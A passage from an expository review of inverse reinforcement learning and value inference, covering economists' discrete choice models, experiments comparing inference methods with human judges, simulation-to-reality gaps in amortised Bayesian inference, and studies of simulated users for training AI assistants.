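Economists have made this kind of prediction for decades. They use dynamic discrete choice, the economic model with nearly the same mathematics as maximum causal entropy IRL, to infer a reward function from a sequence of choices, then use that function to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. The tax has varied so little that past data can't show what a cut would do. Rust and other economists estimated car owners'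 preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then simulated the market under different ones. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Many reward functions fit the same choices here too, so economists usually make several assumptions to arrive at a single one:

- People have *rational expectations*, which means that their beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities.
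- The economist knows the discount factor.
- In each state, the economist knows the reward of one *anchor action*, such as 0 for doing nothing. Alternatively, the reward follows a formula with only a few unknown numbers.
- The random payoffs that only the person can see are unrelated from one moment to the next.

Assuming rational expectations lets economists separate preferences from beliefs by ruling out mistakes like Ana's about the lift. They can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. One study of professional tennis assumed that servers want only to win the game, and used serve directions to infer their beliefs about their chances. As in the experiments with assigned goals, this worked only because the researchers took the goal as known.

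A wrong anchor can also lead to wrong predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the economists set the reward for quitting at 0. Suppose a reader values the last episode at 1 and quitting without knowing the ending at −4. An observer who sets quitting at 0 will infer that the episode is worth 5, which fits the reader's behaviour perfectly. The publisher then starts sending a summary of the ending to anyone who quits, which raises the value of quitting to 0. With β = 1, the observer still expects 99% of such readers to go on to the last episode, but only 73% do.

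Rawat and Rust accept that these assumptions are hard to verify. They also doubt that people are perfect optimisers, given that computers now beat everyone at chess. But they cite evidence that the assumptions can be close enough. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment changed behaviour in the treated group. This is much better evidence than a held-out test, because the model was fitted without data on anyone who received the treatment.

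Even so, a reward function can predict behaviour across many changes without representing what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think that he will always relapse. Assuming that Bob values smoking therefore gives accurate predictions in many settings. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL wouldn't find his true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen circumstances, which is a practical case of the impossibility theorem.

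They still expect a good helper not to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments. They don't consider this paternalism, because the helper would be acting on Bob's own values. People recognise the difference from their experience of addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption.

So the economists' success supports using an inferred reward to predict what people will do more than using it to judge whether they are better off. A government can treat Bob's smoking as a preference when it predicts how many cigarettes he will buy after a tax rise. But to judge whether the tax makes him better off, it needs to know whether he values smoking.

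### Learning how much people share

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to learn a value from people in one setting and apply it in another. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Players had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they could, for 10 points each. Another player, in a neighbouring kitchen, had to walk much further for onions and kept calling for help. Participants could pass an onion across, but this took time away from making their own soups. They didn't know the other player was a computer program.

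The experimenters set the goal of making soup but let participants decide whether to share. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's behaviour with a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL. On a scale where onions in one's own pot were worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

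The researchers trained programs on these rewards and tested them in six new kitchen layouts. In every layout, the program with the Latino group's reward put more value on sharing. The researchers then tested a different problem, in which a program with a good income decides at each step whether to give a unit of money to a poorer one. To apply the reward there, they replaced "other agent has onion" by hand with "other agent has the resource". Again, the program with the Latino group's reward gave more.

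This shows that a learned reward can produce sensible behaviour in a new task. But no people played the new layouts or the donation game, so we don't know whether the people who shared more onions would also give away more money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and they mention a reason for doubt. Maasai men in East Africa play a standard economic game about trust differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

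It also isn't clear what the inferred numbers measure. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers note that gender and politics may affect sharing, so the difference between the groups may not be cultural. Within each group, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a group's reward function would be a poor guide to many of its members. Pay didn't depend on the score, so participants who were generous gave up only points. The researchers also didn't ask what people believed about the other player, so someone who shared an onion hoping to get one back later would look like someone who cared about the other player's soup.

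### Asking people about themselves

An observer could ask participants why they shared and compare their answers with the inferred reward. Agreement between these independent sources would be good evidence, but disagreement is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues, who compared pedestrians' and drivers' inferred planning depth with their questionnaire answers, note that laboratory measures often correlate weakly with self-reports. Laboratory measures also tend to change between sessions. More lifelike tasks may match self-reports better. In the earlier study that supplied Kim and colleagues' highway data, driving performance matched self-reported impulsivity more closely than traditional laboratory measures did.

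Impulsivity and anxiety describe how someone chooses, though, rather than what they want, so a match with these questionnaires supports the planner more than the reward function.

Asking Bob whether he wants to smoke wouldn't necessarily help either if he is in denial. Steinhardt and Evans discuss a more careful version of the idea, which is to trust the choices people make after reflection. Someone who has thought for a long time, consulted experts and tried the alternatives is more likely to choose in line with their values. A machine would then only need to predict these choices. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning this approach into a safe, workable algorithm is still a hard problem. The approach also depends on a normative assumption, since someone has to decide how much reflection is enough and which experts Bob should listen to.

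### Comparing a method with human judges

When people infer what others want, they allow for mistakes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, we assume that they wanted a drink and didn't know the opening hours. An IRL method that assumes full knowledge might infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also mention someone who keeps forgetting a password. Such a method would infer that this person enjoys resetting it. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their values.

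It can even be unclear what counts as an action. Suppose a pilot in a video hits back at an attacker by reflex. Whoever builds the software that labels the pilot's actions has to decide whether to count the blow as a choice that reflects the pilot's values. IRL can't learn the answer, because its data don't include the mental process behind the blow.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and used human judges to test it. The model includes naive and sophisticated people, like those in the gym example, and gives each meal an immediate reward and a delayed one. Suppose cake is worth 6 to Ana when she eats it and −4 one step later, when she feels sluggish, while salad is worth 1 at first and 4 later. With k = 1, the values change as she gets closer:

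| | Cake | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| At her desk, three steps before eating | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 1/4 + 4/5 = 1.05 |
| At the counter | 6 − 4/2 = 4 | 1 + 4/2 = 3 |
| Without discounting | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

If Ana is naive, she sets out to eat salad but ends up eating cake. An observer who only counts what she eats would conclude that she prefers cake, while one who uses this model can interpret her change of mind as a sign of temptation.

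The judges saw a fictional character walking around a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. On one path, the character heads for the café but stops for donuts on the way. On another, the character takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. In the first experiment, 120 judges knew that the character was familiar with the area and had chosen the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for the first path, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for the second.

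In the second experiment, 31 judges saw one path and 40 saw the other, without any background. They wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, some suggested the character didn't know about the closer donut shop. The model and the judges had the same top three explanations for each path, though the model compared only four.

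In the third experiment, 50 judges saw the character eat donuts twice and go to the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed. Evans and colleagues treat this as support for their model, but 54% of 50 is only 27 people, and if all 50 had guessed at random, at least 27 would have chosen the café about a third of the time. The result does suggest that people don't simply count visits, because then nearly everyone would have chosen donuts. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

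The character was fictional, so the judges had no right answer to find. Their agreement with the model shows that its inferences somewhat resemble people's. This is still useful, because if Mindermann and Armstrong are right that people share normative assumptions, comparing a method with human judges is a natural way to test whether it makes the same ones. But a method that agreed with the judges would also reproduce their errors, such as mistaking depression for laziness if most of them did. Evans and colleagues named finding an alternative to human judges as a priority.

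### When people don't see what the observer sees

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies people who plan with a simplified picture of the world, in an experiment where researchers could check the judges as well as the method. For instance, someone may stand in a bike lane because they haven't noticed it is one. An observer who assumes they noticed might conclude that they want to get hit by a bicycle.

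In another of their examples, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she has fast food, and standard IRL infers that she likes it better. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's picture of the world and their reward function together.

They also cite a bound on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world. If the discount factor is 0.9, rewards are no larger than 1, and the person's picture shifts five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, the bound allows a loss of up to 9 out of a maximum possible total of 10. The bound therefore gives little reassurance, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

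In the experiment, simulated walkers crossed three grids containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with gaps in them. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't notice the gaps, so it reached pink in only one grid. Standard IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. Of 100 human judges, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of the three easier cases right. The joint method's inferences correlated at 0.970 with the judges' average answers, compared with 0.757 for standard IRL, but each correlation comes from only four cases.

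So nearly a third of the judges were wrong about a simple preference, even though they had more help than we get when judging the people we meet. The instructions explained that walkers might overlook the gaps, and that everyone goes to their favourite goal if they think they can reach it.

The joint method had the same advantage, since Rane and colleagues knew in advance which detail a walker might miss. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless such details. Some are important, as when people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible.

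Sometimes the observer is the one who lacks information. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, gives the example of an agent that fetches a key from one corner and uses it to open a chest in another. If the record doesn't show whether the agent is holding the key, maximum entropy IRL infers a reward somewhere along the way. The causal version does much better on this example but doesn't solve the general problem. An observer of real people will always be missing something, such as the friend who sits by the cakes in Ana's canteen.

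### Is there a fixed reward function to find?

All these studies assume that stable values underlie a person's behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that even work that models people's mistakes, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that the person's policy stays the same over time.

People's values change. *Data for IRL* observes that we would be unhappy with a powerful AI that acted on the values of people in 1522, and that future generations may feel the same about one that acted on ours. It recommends collecting new data continuously, from many contexts. A commenter doubted that context was a crucial obstacle and thought people's poor planning and limited knowledge were much harder problems.

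These problems are difficult to separate. In the cooking game, half of the participants received onions from the other player in the second round, and they shared significantly more in the third round than in the first. They may have come to care more about the other player, or just learned that sharing was normal in this game. An observer could see from new data that their behaviour had changed, but not whether their values had. The observer could let the reward function vary with the date and the situation, but the more freely it varies, the less the observer can infer from choices on one day or in one situation about choices in another.

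People also have desires about their own desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and want not to want it. A single number for smoking can't represent both desires. An observer could give each its own number, but would still have to decide which desire a helper should act on.

A third difficulty is that people have values about things they have never encountered. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. This inference doesn't require seeing how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

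On this account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic reward plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine lowers her risk from 40% to 10%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, being vaccinated is worth −10 × 0.1 − (−10 × 0.4) = 3 to her. If she believed she was immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

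De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL loses this structure. An observer who sees Miriam get the vaccine may assign a reward to vaccination itself, and a helper would then keep arranging injections after she is immune. That criticism is fair when the observer's model leaves out flu. But IRL distinguishes an action's reward from its value, which includes what the action leads to, and de Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning has the basic tools to represent such connections.

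The argument partly supports the idea of a reward function. If most of a person's values follow from a few basic ones, an observer who found those could predict the rest, even for disasters that have never happened. But the observer would also need to know what the person believes, and those beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or do what they would want if they knew the truth.

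Defenders of IRL can reply that a reward function only has to be a useful approximation, not a real thing in someone's head. Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16–24%. That improvement doesn't depend on travellers having those parameters in their heads. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so an economist who needs only those predictions doesn't have to find the true one.

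This is a good reply for choosing routes, where people broadly agree on what a useful answer looks like. It is less convincing for Bob. A reward function that assigns high reward to smoking is more useful for predicting what he will buy, but one that assigns high reward to his health is more useful for helping him quit, so someone still has to decide which to call his values.

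## Evidence on whether sampled agents resemble people

A method can infer the rewards of sampled agents almost perfectly and still get a real person's values wrong if that person behaves differently from the agents. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour, or by training a system on simulated people and testing it on real ones. The comparisons can be made without knowing what people want, so they can't show whether an inferred value is right. Most trials with real people measure whether the system was helpful or easy to cooperate with, not whether it recovered their values.

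### Measuring the simulation gap

Scientists who simulate epidemics, stars and reaction times have developed many of the methods for comparing simulated data with real data. They often use *amortised Bayesian inference*, a close relative of supervised reward inference. They choose random values for hidden parameters, such as how fast a disease spreads, and simulate the resulting data. Then they train a neural network to infer the parameters from the data. The network outputs a probability for each possible setting of the parameters. Training is slow, but afterwards the network can handle a new data set almost instantly. For Ana, we would treat her reward function as the hidden parameter and her lunches as the data.

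O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, define the *simulation-to-reality gap*, or simulation gap, as:

gap = D(p*(x), p_sim(x))

Here p*(x) is how often each kind of data x occurs in reality, p_sim(x) is how often it occurs in the simulations, and D measures the difference between them. This gap is the difference-in-behaviour term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, so it is zero for the smokers who complain as often as those in the sample but mean something else by it.

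A large gap causes an extra problem for neural networks. Slower Bayesian methods compute each answer from the assumed model, so they give the answer it implies even when the data are unusual. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, explains that a network can instead give an answer that mostly reflects its training data. A network could therefore misinterpret Ana's behaviour both because the sampled agents plan differently from her and because it never learned to handle behaviour like hers.

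The second error can be large. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a standard model of how people make quick choices between two options. They then simulated participants who guessed without thinking on 10% of trials, which the model didn't allow for. This raised the distance between the network's answer and that of a slower method using the same model from 0.25 to 2.66. When the participants' minds instead wandered on 10% of trials, slowing their responses, the distance rose only to 0.55.

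### Checking whether behaviour looks familiar

Schmitt and colleagues also built a detector for simulation gaps, which works as follows:

1. A network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, called its *summary*.
2. Training arranges the summaries of simulated data into a cloud with a known, bell-like shape.
3. The experimenter passes real data through the same network and measures how far their summaries fall from the cloud.
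4. The experimenter sets off an alarm if the distance is greater than all but 5% of the distances for fresh simulated data.

None of these steps requires the true parameters. In the reaction-time test, the fast guesses that harmed the inference most also produced the largest distance. In another test, Schmitt and colleagues altered a model of the Covid-19 epidemic in three ways. The method detected the alterations between 63% and almost 100% of the time from one simulated epidemic, and nearly always from five.

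The misspecification check didn't flag real data from the first months of the epidemic in Germany, which shows only that the data looked typical of the simulations. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the original model was well specified, which is too strong a claim to draw from this result.

The detector can also miss differences that the summary leaves out. Suppose Ana takes salad from Monday to Thursday and cake every Friday for ten weeks, for a total of 40 salads and 10 cakes. If the summary includes only the number of salads, she looks like an ordinary Boltzmann agent who takes salad 80% of the time. If it also includes the days, she looks very unusual, because the chance that such an agent's ten cakes would all fall on Fridays is about one in ten billion.

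Longer summaries aren't always better, however. In one of Schmitt and colleagues' tests, a network that summarized the data in four numbers detected extra noise, while one that used two numbers did not. But the noise barely affected the two-number network's inferences and did more harm to the four-number network's.

In a *posterior predictive check*, a more traditional test, the experimenter infers the parameters, uses them to simulate new data, and compares the simulated data with the real data. For Ana, the experimenter would infer that β × gap is 1.39, simulate fifty lunches, and find the cakes scattered across the week. Schmitt and colleagues consider this test indirect because the simulated data depend on an inference that may be wrong.

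Either test could show that the model doesn't account for Fridays, but not whether to correct it by adding a temptation to the planner or a liking for cake to the reward function.

### How much the corrections recover

One way to correct for a simulation gap is to train the network so that real and simulated data have similar summaries. The network then has to rely on features that the two have in common. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues tested this *alignment* on a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from blurred images (*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, 2025). The table shows the network's error without alignment and with the best version of it.

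| How the test images differed from the training images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| More blur | 0.169 | 0.109 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.326 | 0.207 |
| Two blacked-out rows | 0.326 | 0.173 |
| Digits from another collection, with narrower margins | 0.252 | 0.312 |

Alignment helped in the first three cases, where the images contained damage that the network should ignore. It made results worse in the last case, where the digits themselves were different. The parameters in that case came from outside the training prior, and the network discarded evidence of this when it ignored whatever was unfamiliar.

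That is a problem when inferring values. If Ana goes to the canteen to see a friend, alignment could train the network to ignore the time she spends at the friend's table and treat her as another agent who cares only about food.

At its strongest setting, one alignment method removed all the useful information from the summaries. Elsemüller and colleagues also found that a method could fail drastically on the altered data while doing well on ordinary simulations, so testing it on more sampled agents wouldn't have revealed the failure.

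Another correction uses Bayes' rule to check the network's answers on real data. If Ana takes one salad, hypothesis A says she prefers salad and hypothesis B says she prefers cake, then:

P(salad) = P(salad | A) × P(A) / P(A | salad) = P(salad | B) × P(B) / P(B | salad)

With β = 1 and a prior of 50%, the correct answer for P(A | salad) is 0.731, and both sides equal 0.5. If the network outputs 0.9 instead, the first side is 0.731 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.41 and the second is 0.269 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.35. The mismatch shows that the network is wrong, even though nobody has given the network Ana's preference.

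Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, train the network to remove such mismatches. In a simple test, four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement. They also applied the method to real air passenger numbers from 15 European countries, training on data from eight of them. The network's estimates then agreed closely with those of a slower standard method for all but one country.

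The network's agreement with the slower method is a good result, but it only shows that the network applied the assumed model correctly. If Ana's β is really 0.2, the formula still uses 0.731, so the answer is self-consistent but too confident. Mishra and colleagues also found larger errors when a second network had to estimate the probability of the data under each hypothesis, as might be necessary for a complicated planner with no simple formula.

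O'Callaghan and colleagues propose a third correction, which learns how the real observations differ from the simulated ones. In one test, they simulated an epidemic in which offices recorded 5% too few infections at weekends and added the missing cases on Mondays. This small change made a standard network badly overconfident. The learned error model made the network's confidence nearly correct and lowered its estimation error from 0.67 to 0.44. Self-consistency raised the error to 1.13, but it had to use an estimated probability of the data, and Mishra and colleagues had found it weaker under that condition.

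The learned error model needs more than about 100 real observations and is slightly underconfident when the simulator was already correct. More importantly, the experimenter has to choose what form the errors can take. O'Callaghan and colleagues assume that the errors distort the observations without changing what the parameters mean. This is reasonable for late paperwork, but for Ana it would mean treating everything the sampled agents fail to reproduce as a distortion of her behaviour, when some of it may reflect her values.

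### Robots and game partners that meet unfamiliar people

Supporters of training on simulated users cite OpenAI's robot hand, which learned successfully in varied simulations. He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, tested whether this kind of training also works for robots that assist people. They found that methods that do well when a robot works alone do not work well when it assists a person. An assistive robot's surroundings include a person who is also acting, and the full variety of people is harder to simulate than the full variety of weights and surfaces.

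He et al. suggest that the robot should learn a compact description of how each person behaves and keep adjusting it as they interact. The simulated population then doesn't need to include someone just like the robot's user. They tested this on simulated people from outside the training population, so their work shows how a robot might cope with unfamiliar people but doesn't measure how much real people differ from the training population.

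*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a system called GAMMA with real people in the cooking game *Overcooked*. GAMMA first trains a network on records of simulated or human play. The network learns to represent each partner's style of play as a short list of numbers, and to turn any such list back into moves. By choosing new numbers, the researchers can generate partners that play unlike anyone in the records. A cooperating program then trains with a different generated partner in each game.

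Eighty new players played with the programs in two difficult kitchens. In the harder one, players could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could ruin a dish. A program trained directly on the best simulated population scored 64 points with people, and one trained on partners generated from that population scored 88.

Generating partners didn't help much when the original population lacked a whole strategy. One algorithm for creating simulated players avoided combining strategies that could ruin a game together, so its population contained no players who made tomato soup. GAMMA generated new partners from this population, but none of them learned to use tomatoes either, and the resulting program played poorly with people. A network trained only on different ways of making onion soup may generate players whose methods fall between those, but nothing in its training would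 lead it to generate one who makes tomato soup.

Liang and colleagues improved their results considerably with just 20 to 50 recorded games by people. In the harder kitchen, a program trained with a partner that imitated these human games beat every earlier method that used only simulated players. A version of GAMMA did best in both kitchens. It learned from many simulated games, then used the human games to steer its generated partners towards human play. It beat the best earlier method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other.

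These are large improvements with real people, and participants' ratings mostly agreed with the scores. But everyone in the game wanted to make soup, and the program trained on that goal from the start, so it had to adapt to how people cooked without inferring what they valued.

### Helping people build houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant in a building game based on *Minecraft*. A person tries to build a particular house out of blocks, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. They share a reward of +1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each incorrect one. The game is a version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals instead of the handful in earlier experiments.

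The assistant trained with simulated builders whose plans the experimenters knew. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant soon learned that most of its guesses were wrong and stopped building. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the builder's next actions and the rewards for the assistant's actions, and used a search procedure to plan with these predictions.

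In tests on new houses, a simulated builder working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block changes. With the assistant, it completed 80% with 158 changes, and the assistant built 27% of the house. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation.

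The assistant also learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

This is the most relevant of the transfer studies, because the assistant had to work out part of a hidden goal from human behaviour. The houses it helped with weren't in its training data, so it hadn't just memorised the answers. But the study counted actions and collected ratings instead of measuring how accurately the assistant had inferred each house's plan. Some of the help, such as digging out a foundation, required little knowledge of the plan.

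The goals were also much simpler than people's own values, since participants were building a specific house and an extra block was clearly a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best simulated builders combined imitation of people with planning, which presumably helped the assistant learn how people build. We can't assume the same simulation would capture how people pursue goals they are unsure about.

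### Simulated users who are too easy to please

Developers increasingly use language models to simulate users when they train and test AI assistants. These simulated users don't behave much like real users, although they can talk about almost anything and so could bring the method closer to everyday life than grid and kitchen simulations can.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people the same 165 customer service tasks that developers give to simulated users, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. They compared the results with those of 31 language models playing the user. Their index measures how closely users resemble people on a scale from 0 to 100, combining four aspects of user behavior with the assistant's success rate and the users' ratings of it. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with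 another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

Simulated users were more cooperative than people and varied less in style. They gave most of their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly, while people were more likely to push back. The assistant therefore succeeded more often with simulated users. One of the simulators overrated the assistant's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale.

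These differences matter for inferring values because complaints and hesitations are evidence of what someone wants. A helper trained on simulated customers who state all their requirements at once could learn to treat anything a customer doesn't mention as unimportant. That could be a mistake with Ana, who might not mention soup until the salad has run out.

More capable language models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Four models trained specifically to act like users or other people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below many general-purpose models. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, so the comparison doesn't show how either group would differ from customers who actually needed a flight.

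Measures of realism can miss faults in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users to test whether existing measures would detect them. Some of the faulty users pursued a different goal, approved broken work or favoured a particular assistant. Three existing sets of measures detected five or six faults each, and an adapted version of the measures used by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none.

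One of the faults is especially relevant to inverse reinforcement learning because it confuses, on a small scale, someone's circumstances with their values. To imitate a real user, the software builds a profile from that user's past conversation. If the user was unhappy because the original assistant did bad work, the software can record that unhappiness as a permanent trait. The simulated user then keeps criticising a new assistant even when its work meets all the requirements.

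Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed a new set of measures that detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they also designed the faults. They then tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI systems on projects such as websites and games. They checked whether each simulator ranked the AI systems correctly, matched users' overall patterns of behaviour, and preserved individual users' goals, constraints and personalities. No simulator was best on all three. A simulated population can match people's average behaviour even when many of the simulated users have different goals from the people they represent.

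### Whether better simulated users make better assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator affects real users. They trained copies of the same assistant, varying only the simulated user. Some simulators were language models simply told to act as users. Another started from the same language model but was trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

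The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator scored better with its simulated users during training, but in a study with 283 people it was no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the human-fitted simulator won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with role-playing.

The researchers also tested the assistants on 1,024 conversations taken from real use, with a checklist for judging each answer:

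| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing language model | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, but starting with a real user's first message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing with a variety of personalities | 57.7% |
| Language model trained on real users' messages | 61.5% |

More realistic and varied role-playing helped, but training on human messages helped more. A larger language model improved the human-fitted simulator but gave little or no benefit to the role-playing ones. The human-fitted simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing, where a good answer depends on what the user wants, and no clear advantage in mathematics or programming.

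Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on the kind of open-ended conversation that their simulator had learned from. This may explain why their results differ from the low scores of the specially trained simulators in the customer service study. One of those simulators, UserLM-8B, was trained in a similar way to theirs but scored only 62.0. Human data seem to help most when the people and tasks are similar to those in the final use, which is hard to arrange for human values as a whole.

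The researchers also found that assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the human-fitted simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with role-playing users. Developers could therefore easily check for problems before trying an assistant with people by testing it on kinds of simulated users that they kept out of its training.

Even the simulator fitted to human data didn't have known values. A language model summarized what the user wanted in each original conversation, and other language models used this summary to judge the assistant during training. If the summary was wrong, the assistant learned to satisfy a goal the user never had. The user study shows which assistant people preferred, but not whether either assistant had identified their reasons for asking.

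### Would a wider variety of agents help?

One response to all these differences is to sample more varied agents, so that people are more likely to resemble at least some of them. GAMMA gives good evidence for this, since generating more varied partners improved the results with people, while leaving out tomato soup made them worse. An experimenter can't list every human habit, but a broad enough sample might contain something close to most of them.

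However, a wider sample can make the inference less certain. Suppose half the agents prefer salad, half prefer cake, and all of them take the dish they prefer 80% of the time. If Ana takes salad at 80 of 100 lunches, a network trained on these agents will give a probability of almost 100% that she prefers it. Now suppose the experimenter, to account for people who diet or deny themselves pleasures, makes a third of each group take the dish they prefer only 20% of the time. Ana could then be an ordinary agent who prefers salad or a self-denying one who prefers cake. The network will give a 67% probability that she prefers salad, and watching another thousand lunches with the same pattern won't change it.

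If half the agents are self-denying, the probability falls to 50%, and her lunches are no evidence of which dish she prefers. As the experimenter adds more kinds of planner, the method gets closer to the case in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, where any reward function can explain any behaviour. The 67% figure also depends entirely on how many self-denying agents the experimenter chooses to include.

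Supporters of wider sampling can reply that an uncertain answer is better than a confident mistake. If a third of the people who behave like Ana are denying themselves, the narrow sample makes the helper nearly certain of a conclusion that is wrong a third of the time. A helper that is only 67% sure has a reason to ask her, or at least to keep both dishes available. This is a good argument if the experimenter has the proportions roughly right. If hardly anyone denies themselves, the wider sample makes the helper hesitate needlessly.

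More kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two explanations. A self-denying person might look at the cakes for longer or talk about them more. But the experimenter would have to build these habits into the sampled agents and decide which habits go with which preference. If the experimenter matches them the wrong way round, Ana's behaviour will fall within the range of the sampled agents' behaviour, and the network will infer the wrong preference with high confidence.

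The successful transfer studies mostly avoided this problem. GAMMA varied how its partners played but kept their goal the same, so the extra variety couldn't make the goal less clear. AssistanceZero varied the goal widely, but its simulated builders were all trying to build the house in their plan. A method for inferring human values has to handle people who differ in both what they want and how well they pursue it, and the ambiguity comes from that combination.

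### Human data, labelled people and abstaining

Fitting the agents to human data can improve the mix without making it much more varied. GAMMA's best version did this with a few dozen games, and Suh and colleagues did it with a large collection of messages. But an experimenter can't work out from records of behaviour how many self-denying agents to include.

We could estimate this number from people whose preferences we know. With 100 such people who take salad 80% of the time, we could estimate the share who prefer salad to within about nine percentage points. O'Callaghan and colleagues mention methods that correct a network using a small set of real observations with known parameters, but they say such a set is often unavailable. For people's preferences, the nearest substitutes are participants with assigned goals and people whose self-reports we trust, though neither group is sure to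 be typical.

A helper could also decline to infer what someone wants when their behaviour looks unfamiliar. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using their detector to find data sets on which the network may be unreliable, then analysing those with a slower method. For Ana, the slower method would correct the network's errors but would still use the same assumptions about how she plans. It would be safer for the helper to ask her what she wants or leave the choice to her.

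An alarm set at 5% would make the helper abstain for one in twenty people who do match the sampled agents. Abstaining can also conflict with wider sampling. If no one in the sample eats cake only on Fridays, Ana's lunches set off the alarm and the helper leaves her alone. If the experimenter then adds agents who eat cake on Fridays because they like it, the alarm stops and the helper starts bringing Ana cake.
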